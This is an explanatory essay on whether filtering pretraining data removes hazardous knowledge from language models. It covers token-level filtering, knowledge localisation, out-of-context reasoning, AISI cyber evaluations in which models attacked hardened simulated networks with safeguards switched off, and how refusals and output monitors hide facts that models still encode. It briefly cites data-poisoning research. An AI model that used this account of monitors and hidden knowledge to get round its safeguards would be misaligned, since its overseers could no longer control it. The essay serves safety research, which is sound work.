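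In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford use this case to argue for filtering individual tokens. They chose medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Their classifier labels each token in context, so "virus" counts as medical in an article about measles but not in one about computer security. They keep the page and either replace the medical tokens with a placeholder or leave them visible without training the model to predict them. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

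Rathi and Radford express the effect as a "compute slowdown". They first measure how badly a filtered model predicts medical text (its loss). Then they work out how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally badly, and compare the two amounts:

slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

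When medical tokens were replaced with a placeholder in the training text, the largest models predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, with the filtered models matching unfiltered ones trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a moderate difference in loss, not to 7,000 times less medical knowledge. If each tenfold increase in computation reduced loss by 11%, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss about 19% higher. The exact figure of 7,000 is also somewhat uncertain. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computation, and 7,000 is nearly four, so they probably had to extend the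 trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained.

In other tests, which don't depend on this calculation, the filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical examinations, one Indian and one American. They often answered common health questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

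The filtered models knew little medicine but could still recognise it. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier to separate medical from non-medical tokens using each model's internal representations. It worked almost as well for filtered models as for unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease was harder for the filtered models. A filtered model and an unfiltered one can therefore both identify a passage as medical when only the unfiltered one can answer the medical question in it. This is direct evidence against premise 2, the step from similar representations to the same facts.

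### Whether larger models fill the gap

In experiments so far, filtered models have fallen further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as model size increased. If capability itself supplied the missing information, the gap should have narrowed. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured increased with model size for both token and document filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap on removed subjects widened with scale, while the gap on other subjects stayed small.

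The protein models suggest why. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Larger models learn more from their training data, and only the unfiltered models had viral data to learn from. The 36% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. Maiwald and colleagues also found that one family of viruses accounted for most of the effect, and that for some other families filtering made almost no difference to this test.

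These language models are all much smaller than the largest current ones. Among the filtering experiments described here that state a model size, O'Brien and colleagues used the largest models, with 6.9 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has over 200 times as many. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently large model might acquire a dangerous capability from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few in its prompt.

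Some evidence for this worry comes from research on data poisoning, in which somebody plants documents in a model's training data. Shilov and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. If models learn facts in the same way, the number of documents that a filter misses matters more than the percentage. A filter that misses 2% of the relevant pages lets through 20 out of 1,000, but 2,000 out of 100,000.

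This difference matters because models learn facts through repetition. The small models that Lu and colleagues tested could hardly memorise facts seen fewer than about 35 times. By that standard, 20 leftover pages might be too few for a model to learn Quillbeck's founding year, but 2,000 would be plenty. A filter with a fixed error rate should therefore work better for obscure facts than for widely repeated ones. Larger models may learn from fewer repetitions, however, so filters would have to catch more of the text about both kinds of fact.

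Rathi and Radford partly answer their own warning. They expect that a large model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give a monitor more to detect than a short answer from memory. This helps a company that runs the model itself, but not one that has released the parameters.

### Confining what the filter misses

Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from hazardous documents that filtering misses. They used knowledge localisation, which reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. The developer deletes that part after training.

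One method reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups. Text that a classifier confidently identifies as the unwanted subject can change only the reserved parameters. Text that it confidently identifies as something else trains the other parameters while the reserved ones are switched off, so that the model learns to work without them. Text that the classifier is unsure about can change all the parameters. After training, setting the reserved parameters to zero should remove the model's knowledge of the subject and leave the rest mostly intact.

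The method would seem to fail for unwanted text in the uncertain group, since nothing forces that text into the reserved part. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one experiment they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, among the uncertain text. After they had deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The amount that leaked into the rest of the model was therefore equivalent to

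965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

of the missed text. With ordinary filtering, it would be 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from everything that the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues think that the reserved part becomes the model's habitual place for Spanish early on, so that even unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those parameters. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these are tiny.

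In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They relied on Wikipedia's own topic labels, which inevitably miss some biology in articles about other things. At the same level of general ability, localisation removed more biology than a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and more than a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation required about 5% or 6% more computation. When they retrained the models on biology, the localised and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens of text to catch up, while a model that had undergone unlearning needed only 13 million.

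Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules, one for each restricted subject. Switching off a module gave results close to those of training a separate model on filtered data. Their experiment with simple stories sorted by topic shows a limit of both methods. A model that had never seen a story from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that was 65% of the way through its training. With a module switched off instead, the figure was 61%. Stories about deadlines use mostly the same words and sentences as other stories, so filtering them out removes only what is specific to deadlines. Medicine, by comparison, has much more vocabulary and factual content of its own.

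Unlike filtering, localisation lets the model learn the unwanted knowledge during training. A developer can then remove the reserved part of the model for general use and keep the full version for trusted users. The same training run thus produces two models of similar general ability, one of which largely lacks the hazardous information.

### Removing the evidence for single facts

*Under the Influence* (November 2026) provides perhaps the strongest evidence against filtering. To remove the text supporting particular facts, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the two names was fairly rare, they also deleted sentences that mentioned it alone. Accuracy fell by 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, which seems very small for so much deletion.

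But those points are a net change. The full models knew only about a fifth of the facts in question, and the filtered models learned some facts that the full models had not. The paper reports the number of facts, the accuracies and the losses, and the other entries here follow by arithmetic:

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts with enough supporting text | 601 | 3,221 |
| Known to the full model | about 113 (18.8%) | about 660 (20.5%) |
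| Known to the full model but not the filtered one | 52 | 261 |
| Known to the filtered model but not the full one | about 30 | about 158 |
| Net change in accuracy | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |

The filtered models therefore failed on 46% and 40% of the facts that the full models knew. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the format of the test. If a model has seen little about Warsaw, it is less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and can give the right answer, Prague, instead.

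This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. More than half of the known facts survived. Some probably survived because other sentences supported them, and some because the name-matching missed an alternative spelling or nickname. A model can also guess a common answer and happen to be right. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the losses and gains may be random.

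Deleting individual sentences also leaves a model far more text from which to recover a fact than deleting a whole subject does. Sindlinger and colleagues left most of the surrounding text about Poland in place, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything that used their subject's vocabulary.

### Useful and dangerous knowledge in the same text

Removing a whole subject from the training data makes a model less useful to people who need that subject. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities, but says that large collections are difficult to filter because of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

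In the small-scale Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter removed more biology than the weak one because it also dropped related articles, but it left the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Token filtering and localisation reduce this loss, but they can't prevent it where the same sentence would help both a doctor and a criminal.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping dual-use knowledge in the model. Its method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining, and aims for a model that keeps its scientific knowledge but still refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues object to this general approach. They argue that a model still acquires the hazardous knowledge from marked text, so a user might extract it.

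This dispute is about whether developers should remove hazardous text, rather than whether they can. If most companies decide that virology is too useful to remove, most capable models will contain it, but only because their developers chose to keep it.

### What the tests can't establish

WMDP-Bio measures whether a model knows certain facts. Helping someone cause real harm may also require a model to interpret images, use tools and carry out long tasks, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A model could therefore do well on the test and still be of little practical use to an attacker. A model that does badly could still be dangerous if it can work out the missing facts or look them up.

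The filters have a similar limitation. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find text that contains medical knowledge, which isn't necessarily the text that makes a model good at medicine. A passage about statistics might help a model interpret a clinical trial, but a medical filter would leave it in.

Filtering is also better suited to facts than to behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, and can pick up those tendencies almost anywhere. They contrast this with specialised scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. If they are right,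 incompressible facts such as founding years should be among the easiest things to filter out.

### What developers say they remove

Most leading developers say they filter their pretraining data in some way. In February 2026, Rathi and Radford described basic filtering as part of most frontier laboratories' safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Shilov and colleagues also list Anthropic among the developers that filter. Some developers of specialised models now do the same. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

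In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering hazardous text gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result. Chen and colleagues give more detail about their methods at Anthropic, but they describe experimental models and don't state whether any released version of Claude was trained on filtered data. The later papers still cite developers' documents from 2024 and 2025 as evidence of filtering, so they don't establish what the same companies do in late 2026.

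"Filtering for harmful content" does not always include removing hazardous science. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses nearly that phrase, but it describes removing duplicate text, sexual content and personal information, and leaves tailored detection of "individual harms" to future filters. A model filtered this way could still have been trained on every virology paper in the collection.

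## Working out information that was never in the training data

A model may still be able to work out information that was filtered out of its training data. The capability version of the argument depends on this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are not enough to settle whether it's possible, because they were much weaker at reasoning than current systems.

Information theory sets one firm limit. Call the missing fact Z, the training data D, and the model's answer A. If the model computes its answer from the training data alone, then

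I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; D)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, and it holds however large the model is and however long it reasons. Reasoning can bring out what the training text implies about Z, but can't add anything that the text left open.

Suppose Quillbeck's founding year could be any of 500 years, and the remaining text describes a Georgian market hall, which narrows the choice to 50. The text supplies log₂(500/50), or about 3.3 bits, and another 5.6 bits are missing. If the 50 years are equally likely, a model of any size can do no better than guess correctly one time in 50.

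The limit matters a great deal for some kinds of information and hardly at all for others.

### What reasoning alone can supply

The serial number on Quillbeck's fire engine is an arbitrary record. Somebody assigned it, nothing else depends on it, and reasoning can't recover it.

Consequences of general laws are the opposite case. If the town's church tower is 45 metres high, a stone dropped from the top reaches the ground (ignoring air resistance) after

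t = √(2h / g) = √(2 × 45 / 9.81) ≈ 3.0 seconds.

No training text has to mention the stone, but the model needs the tower's height, which is a recorded fact, and it has to be able to finish the calculation. That isn't always possible. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product, the primes follow from it by arithmetic, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. Information should therefore count as derivable only if deriving it takes no more computation than somebody would actually use.

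Other questions need an experiment, though good reasoning can make it smaller. A gardener might want to know which of 20 new tomato varieties will ripen best in Quillbeck's clay soil. The gardener might use botany to rule out 15 of them, but would still have to plant the other five.

Reading an explanation doesn't give a person practical skill. A model can derive the frequencies of a piano's strings and explain how to tune them, but someone who reads the explanation still can't tune a piano. Coaching may help more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes models as increasingly able to support laboratory work as it happens. The AI publication Transformer, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, reports that novices in AISI's studies could succeed at hard laboratory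 tasks with a model's help. So a lack of practical skill is less of a safeguard than it used to be, although the person still has to do the work.

A model can also work out information by applying a general ability to something new. Suppose a bakery's ordering program accepts an order for minus three loaves. If someone wrote the program last week, no model's training text describes the mistake. But the code determines how the program behaves, so a model that can read the code may have everything it needs to find the mistake. Finding it takes much the same ability as writing a program without one, so a developer can hardly remove that ability from a model that is supposed to help programmers.

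Hazardous information can be any of these kinds, and one set of instructions may mix several. The capability version is most plausible when the missing part follows from general laws or from material the model can inspect, and least plausible when that part is a record.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Even when a record is left out of the training data, a model may be able to work it out from other pages. For example, one page might mention that Quillbeck's market hall opened in 1754, and another that the town was twelve years old at the time. Neither page states the founding year, 1742, so a filter that searched for "1742" would keep both.

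*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints during training, without writing out any reasoning. The paper calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out-of-context" because the hints appear in training but not in the prompt, and "inductive" because the model has to draw one conclusion from many examples.

In one of its five tasks, "Connecting the Dots" replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with meaningless labels such as "City 50337". It then trained GPT-3.5 further on distances and directions between these places and known cities, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify a hidden city from a close neighbour, and the distances included some added noise.

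When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to respond to other questions. When asked which food was typical of a hidden city, they gave the correct option a probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries and no training example mentioned food.

Another task used examples of the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions. The models could often write out a simple function such as x + 14. They also managed x + 883, which they are unlikely to have seen defined before, but they struggled with more complicated functions.

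The coin task shows most clearly that the models combined many examples. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. Each training example contained far too little information to distinguish them. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but Treutlein and colleagues could use the probabilities the models gave to identify which coin a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

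GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the models may differ in more than size.

Several features of the experiment make 56% a poor estimate of the chance that a filtered model would recover a hazardous fact. The hidden cities were among the most famous in the world, and GPT-3.5 already knew where they were and what people ate there. It had to work out which of these cities a new label referred to, and a model trained without any text about Paris could not have identified Paris this way. The training examples were also all relevant, whereas in ordinary pretraining a few hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. Treutlein and colleagues thought that current models were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but they were writing when GPT-4 was current.

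Models in 2026 can also reason at length before they answer, which the experiment did not allow. A model that has stored both hints about the market hall can recall them and subtract 12 from 1754. But both are obscure facts, so a model may not have stored them.

Much of the later research concerns hidden traits rather than hidden facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises a study in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make choices that fitted a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts a result in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025)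 examines a related inference, in which a model uses facts from its earlier training to explain examples it sees later.

These findings make it more plausible that models connect distant parts of their training data, but they don't show how a 2026 model would score on the hidden cities. A trait that appears in every example is also much easier to pick up than a founding year that has to be inferred from two pages.

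### A genome model trained without some viruses

The genome model Evo 2 provides a test in which real data was withheld from training. It learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its larger version has 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes such as animals and plants.

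Much of a genome's exact sequence is a record of evolutionary accidents, but the genome is also partly a consequence of general laws, since the same chemistry governs proteins in a virus and in a mushroom. If the capability version is right, a model that knows enough biology could work out at least the part that follows from those laws.

Evo 2 performed poorly when used to predict the excluded sequences directly. Researchers later gave it some ability to do so by training it further on the kind of data that had been excluded. As with the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, the missing information came from the new data, not from reasoning.

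However, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that Evo 2's internal representations were still useful for the excluded class. Without changing the model's parameters, the researchers used a linear probe, which reads the model's internal numbers, to predict properties of a sequence. For some properties, the probe did about as well on Evo 2 as on a model trained without filtering.

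This counts in favour of the capability version. What Evo 2 learned from other genomes carried over to genomes it had never seen, so a model can still learn something about a class of records that was left out of its training data. But researchers train a probe on examples whose answers they have already measured, and those measurements supply part of the information. Predicting a property of a given sequence is also much easier than producing a missing one. The result therefore suggests that general regularities transfer, but it doesn't show that Evo 2 recovered the missing records.

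Closing some gaps also requires laboratory work. Evo 2's developers, whose work is described in Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*, note that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. This limits how quickly anyone can check a model's designs, however good its predictions become.

### Cyber capability

The capability version is strongest in computer security. A flaw in a program comes from the program's code and the system that runs it, so an attacker may not need any secret record to find it. The skill also builds on ordinary programming. A developer could filter security manuals out of the training data but would still want the model to understand code, find errors and use a computer.

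Measurements of the two skills fit this account. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports the length of security tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February, AISI had estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The research organisation METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Similar rates are what one would expect if the skills were closely linked, but they don't prove that one causes the other, since both could depend on better reasoning or longer training.

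Two models from different companies then beat the trend by a wide margin. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. Nobody was defending either network, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected organisations.

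Open-weight models have followed some months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared them with closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

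Later comparisons also find a gap between open-weight and closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026, the testing company Vals ran models on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21.

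The gap can also depend on the test. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used a benchmark that, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as far behind the leading American models.

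So any claim about what "every capable model" can do in this field needs a date. If the recent pattern continues, an ability that one or two companies' models have today may appear within a year in models that anyone can download.

Even so, none of these scores shows that the models store the same information. Two models could both find the mistake in the bakery's program after learning from entirely different code. They could also find it in different ways, one by recalling a similar mistake and the other by tracing what happens when a number is negative. The results can't be extended to other fields either, as AISI warns in its comparison of open and closed models. A model that is six months behind in computer security might be years behind in a field that depends more on obscure records.

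### Evidence that models found something new

A high score on a security test may come from memory. If the security flaws used in the test are a year old, the model may have learned from text that describes them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark that the two institutes used for Kimi K3. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, which are less likely to have been described in its training text. The 61-point drop doesn't measure memorisation, because the newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit. The 39% score is more informative about whether the model can work out attacks for itself, since a model that could only repeat published attacks should have scored close to zero on flaws that were new to it. But outsiders can't be sure that these flaws were new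 to the model without knowing exactly when its training data ends.

A test in December 2026 provides better evidence. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and, unlike its earlier networks, no deliberate route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. The two Astra models succeeded in 23 completed runs between them. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that they had no internet access during the test. They can't have looked up the solution, and there was no planned solution for anyone to have published.

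AISI had not seen this behaviour in earlier models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the work as "original and experimental security research". The models may still have relied on many techniques from their training data, but they worked out how to adapt and combine these on an unfamiliar network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the conditions that favoured the models: AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. All the models tested came from one company, so Zero Energy can't yet show that every developer's best model has the same ability. AISI plans to test others.

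These caveats limit what the test shows about real attacks, but they matter less for the capability version. There were no published accounts of an attack on Zero Energy, so a developer's attempt to remove them from the training data would have had no effect.

Still, the models succeeded by experimenting as well as reasoning. They formed hypotheses, tested them on the network and used the results to choose what to try next. Each trial gave them information about this network that wasn't in their parameters.

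### How search and experiments change the limit

The data processing inequality limits a model that works only from its training data. A search tool or an experiment gives the model new data, and the limit rises by the amount of information the new data adds.

Search is most useful for finding records, because a model can't work them out by reasoning. If an enthusiast has listed the serial numbers of old fire engines on a website, a model can find the right one in seconds. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information missing from their training data when a prompt supplied it. Filtering therefore offers little protection when information is easy to find online, and more when records are unpublished, expensive or scattered across specialist sources. Better reasoning also helps, because a model that can identify what it lacks can search for it more efficiently.

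How much experiments help depends on what each attempt reveals. Suppose a filtered model has worked out all but three details of a cake recipe, and each detail has five plausible values. That leaves 125 possible recipes (5³), so a single guess is right less than 1% of the time. If the baker can test each detail separately, 15 trials are enough to try every value. But if the cake fails unless all three details are right, the baker may need to bake all 125 versions. If the model could rule out two values of each detail, the maximum would fall to 9 trials in the first case and 27 in the second.

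In computer security, trials are quick and cheap, and a failed trial often returns a specific error. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, including all failed attempts. Laboratory experiments can take weeks, use up materials and fail for no obvious reason. A model can help choose and interpret these experiments, but it can't make cells grow faster.

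Data filtering is therefore unlikely to keep a strong general-purpose model from finding software flaws. In biology and chemistry, better models will probably recover more of the general principles that a filter removes, which fits what O'Brien expects, that filtering will become less effective as capabilities improve. Models should lack unpublished records and unpredictable results for longer, because they need a source or an experiment to get them. Specialists would have to judge how much of a dangerous task depends on each kind of information, and public tests of proxy knowledge don't measure it.

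The evidence also has a large gap. The filtered language models of known size are small, and most barely reason, while the models that AISI tests are powerful but have training data that outsiders can't inspect. A direct test would take two large models that differ only in whether a harmless subject, such as cheese-making, was filtered out of their training data. Researchers could give both models time to reason, then add a search tool, and then let them propose experiments and see the results. They would have to score records, principles and experimental results separately, because a single average could hide that a model had recovered every principle but no records. They would also need to count the hints that the filter missed, because a correct answer might come from a few remaining pages about cheese.

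## The difference between holding information and giving it out

Premise 4 of the representation version is that guardrails change what a model outputs without changing what it contains. This is largely correct, but it makes the rest of the argument harder to test. If a guardrail can stop a model from giving out a fact it holds, nobody can tell what a model holds just by reading its answers.

### Four states of a fact

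Four terms describe whether a model holds Quillbeck's founding year and gives it out. The year is encoded internally if the model's parameters carry it in any form. It is retrievable if the model gives it in answer to at least one question that doesn't contain it. It is produced in ordinary use if the model gives it when a typical user asks a plain question. It is permitted if the guardrails let that answer reach that user.

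"Encoded" is the hardest of these to pin down. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger use a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the text about it would have been different, and a model trained on that text might have ended up with predictably different parameters. If so, the parameters encode the year. If the parameters would have been the same apart from the randomness of training, they contain nothing about it. With θ for the parameters and Y for the right answer, the model encodes the answer when

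I(θ; Y) > 0

where I is again mutual information.

A fact can be in some of these states and not in others. The guardrails on Model C, which never encountered Quillbeck, permit it to state the founding year, but it has no year to state. Another model might write "1742" only for a monitor to block the answer before the user sees it. A third might give the year when someone asks about the town's anniversaries but not when someone asks how old the town is. Testers who see only the answers can easily mistake one state for another:

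| What a tester sees | What the tester may conclude | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model declines to give the year. | It holds the year. | It declines all such questions, including ones it couldn't answer. |
| The model gives the wrong year. | It never learned the year. | It encodes the year, but this question doesn't bring it out. |
| The model gives the right year after a web search. | Its parameters contain the year. | It found the year on the town's website. |
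| The model stops giving the year after unlearning. | The developer has deleted the year. | The unlearning blocks the answer and leaves the year in the parameters. |

People who believe that all models hold the same facts tend to treat refusals as a sign of hidden knowledge, while those who doubt it tend to treat wrong answers as a sign of ignorance. Wrong answers are better evidence of ignorance than refusals are of hidden knowledge, but they are still weaker evidence than they seem.

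### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't express

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what three open-weight models encode with what they express. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers had each model write 1,000 answers to every question and used another language model to mark them. If the correct answer wasn't among the 1,000, they added it to the list.

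They then formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer from the list, and scored the model on that question:

K = pairs in which the right answer ranks higher / all pairs

The score depends on how one ranks the answers. An external ranking uses only the probabilities that the model gives to words, such as how likely it is to write each answer or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For an internal ranking, Gekhman and colleagues applied a linear probe to the model's internal numbers for each question and candidate answer. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned these answers itself.

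One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma usually answered "BMW". The list had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

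Across the experiment, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external ranking. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 is 40%), so they don't mean that a model fails to express 40% of the facts it encodes.

For 9% of the questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck. If a list has 20 different wrong answers, a random ranking puts the right one on top about 5% of the time (1/21). The probe may also respond to general plausibility, such as whether an author's name fits the language of the book. But the probe beat the external rankings for every model and every type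 of question, which is unlikely to happen by luck alone.

Even where the knowledge is real, the probe shows only that the model can recognise the right answer, not that it can recall it, because the researchers had to put that answer on the list. This hardly matters for a founding year, since there may be only 500 candidates. But a cake recipe with ten steps and ten options for each step has ten billion possible versions, and a model that could only recognise the right one would be of little use to a baker. Gekhman and colleagues met the same limit when they used the probe to choose among a model's own 1,000 answers. Accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list.

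A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a fact. If other models differ as much as Gemma and Llama did, two of them could encode the same facts and still score differently on a quiz. But *Inside-Out* doesn't support premise 2, because it didn't test whether the three models encoded the same facts.

### What it takes to know a fact

Does a model know a fact if it can recognise the answer but never gives it? Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, applied five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. By the strictest, a model knows something if it is true, the model believes it, and the belief is consistent with everything else the model believes. Two others require a justification for the belief, or that the model arrived at it by aiming at the truth. A more practical definition asks whether the belief leads to correct predictions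 on relevant matters. (The remaining one treats knowledge as a basic notion that other concepts can't explain.)

Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on a small Llama 3 model, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals, but it also answered that they lay eggs and that mammals don't, and these answers can't all be true. It therefore didn't know that platypuses are mammals by the definition that requires full consistency. But it could correctly explain why they count as mammals despite their oddities, so it knew by the definition that requires a justification. It also met the practical definition, because predicting that a mammal doesn't lay eggs is nearly always right.

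Experts also disagree. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, whether language models know things now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

We can answer the question about hazardous information before they agree. People can learn Quillbeck's founding year from a tourist brochure, even though the brochure doesn't know anything. Still, the definitions help show what one correct answer can't establish. A model might guess the founding year correctly, but the user would have no reason to trust that answer more than a wrong guess. A model might also state one step of a procedure correctly and contradict it in the next, much as the Llama model contradicted itself about platypuses. The practical definition is probably the most useful for judging risk, because someone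 following a long procedure needs the model to be right repeatedly.

### What each guardrail changes

Refusal training adjusts a model's parameters so that it refuses certain requests. This can stop the model from giving out a fact in ordinary use, even though the parameters still encode it. An output monitor works outside the model and blocks answers it classifies as dangerous, so the model may produce a fact that the user never sees. An access limit changes only who can use the model, or who can use it with fewer restrictions.

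Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a system that combines all of these. Classifiers screen requests and answers in real time, and more powerful classifiers look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic can exempt users whose work requires it, after checking who they are. It also pays outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and can often repair a weakness within ten days. None of these measures deletes information from the model's parameters.

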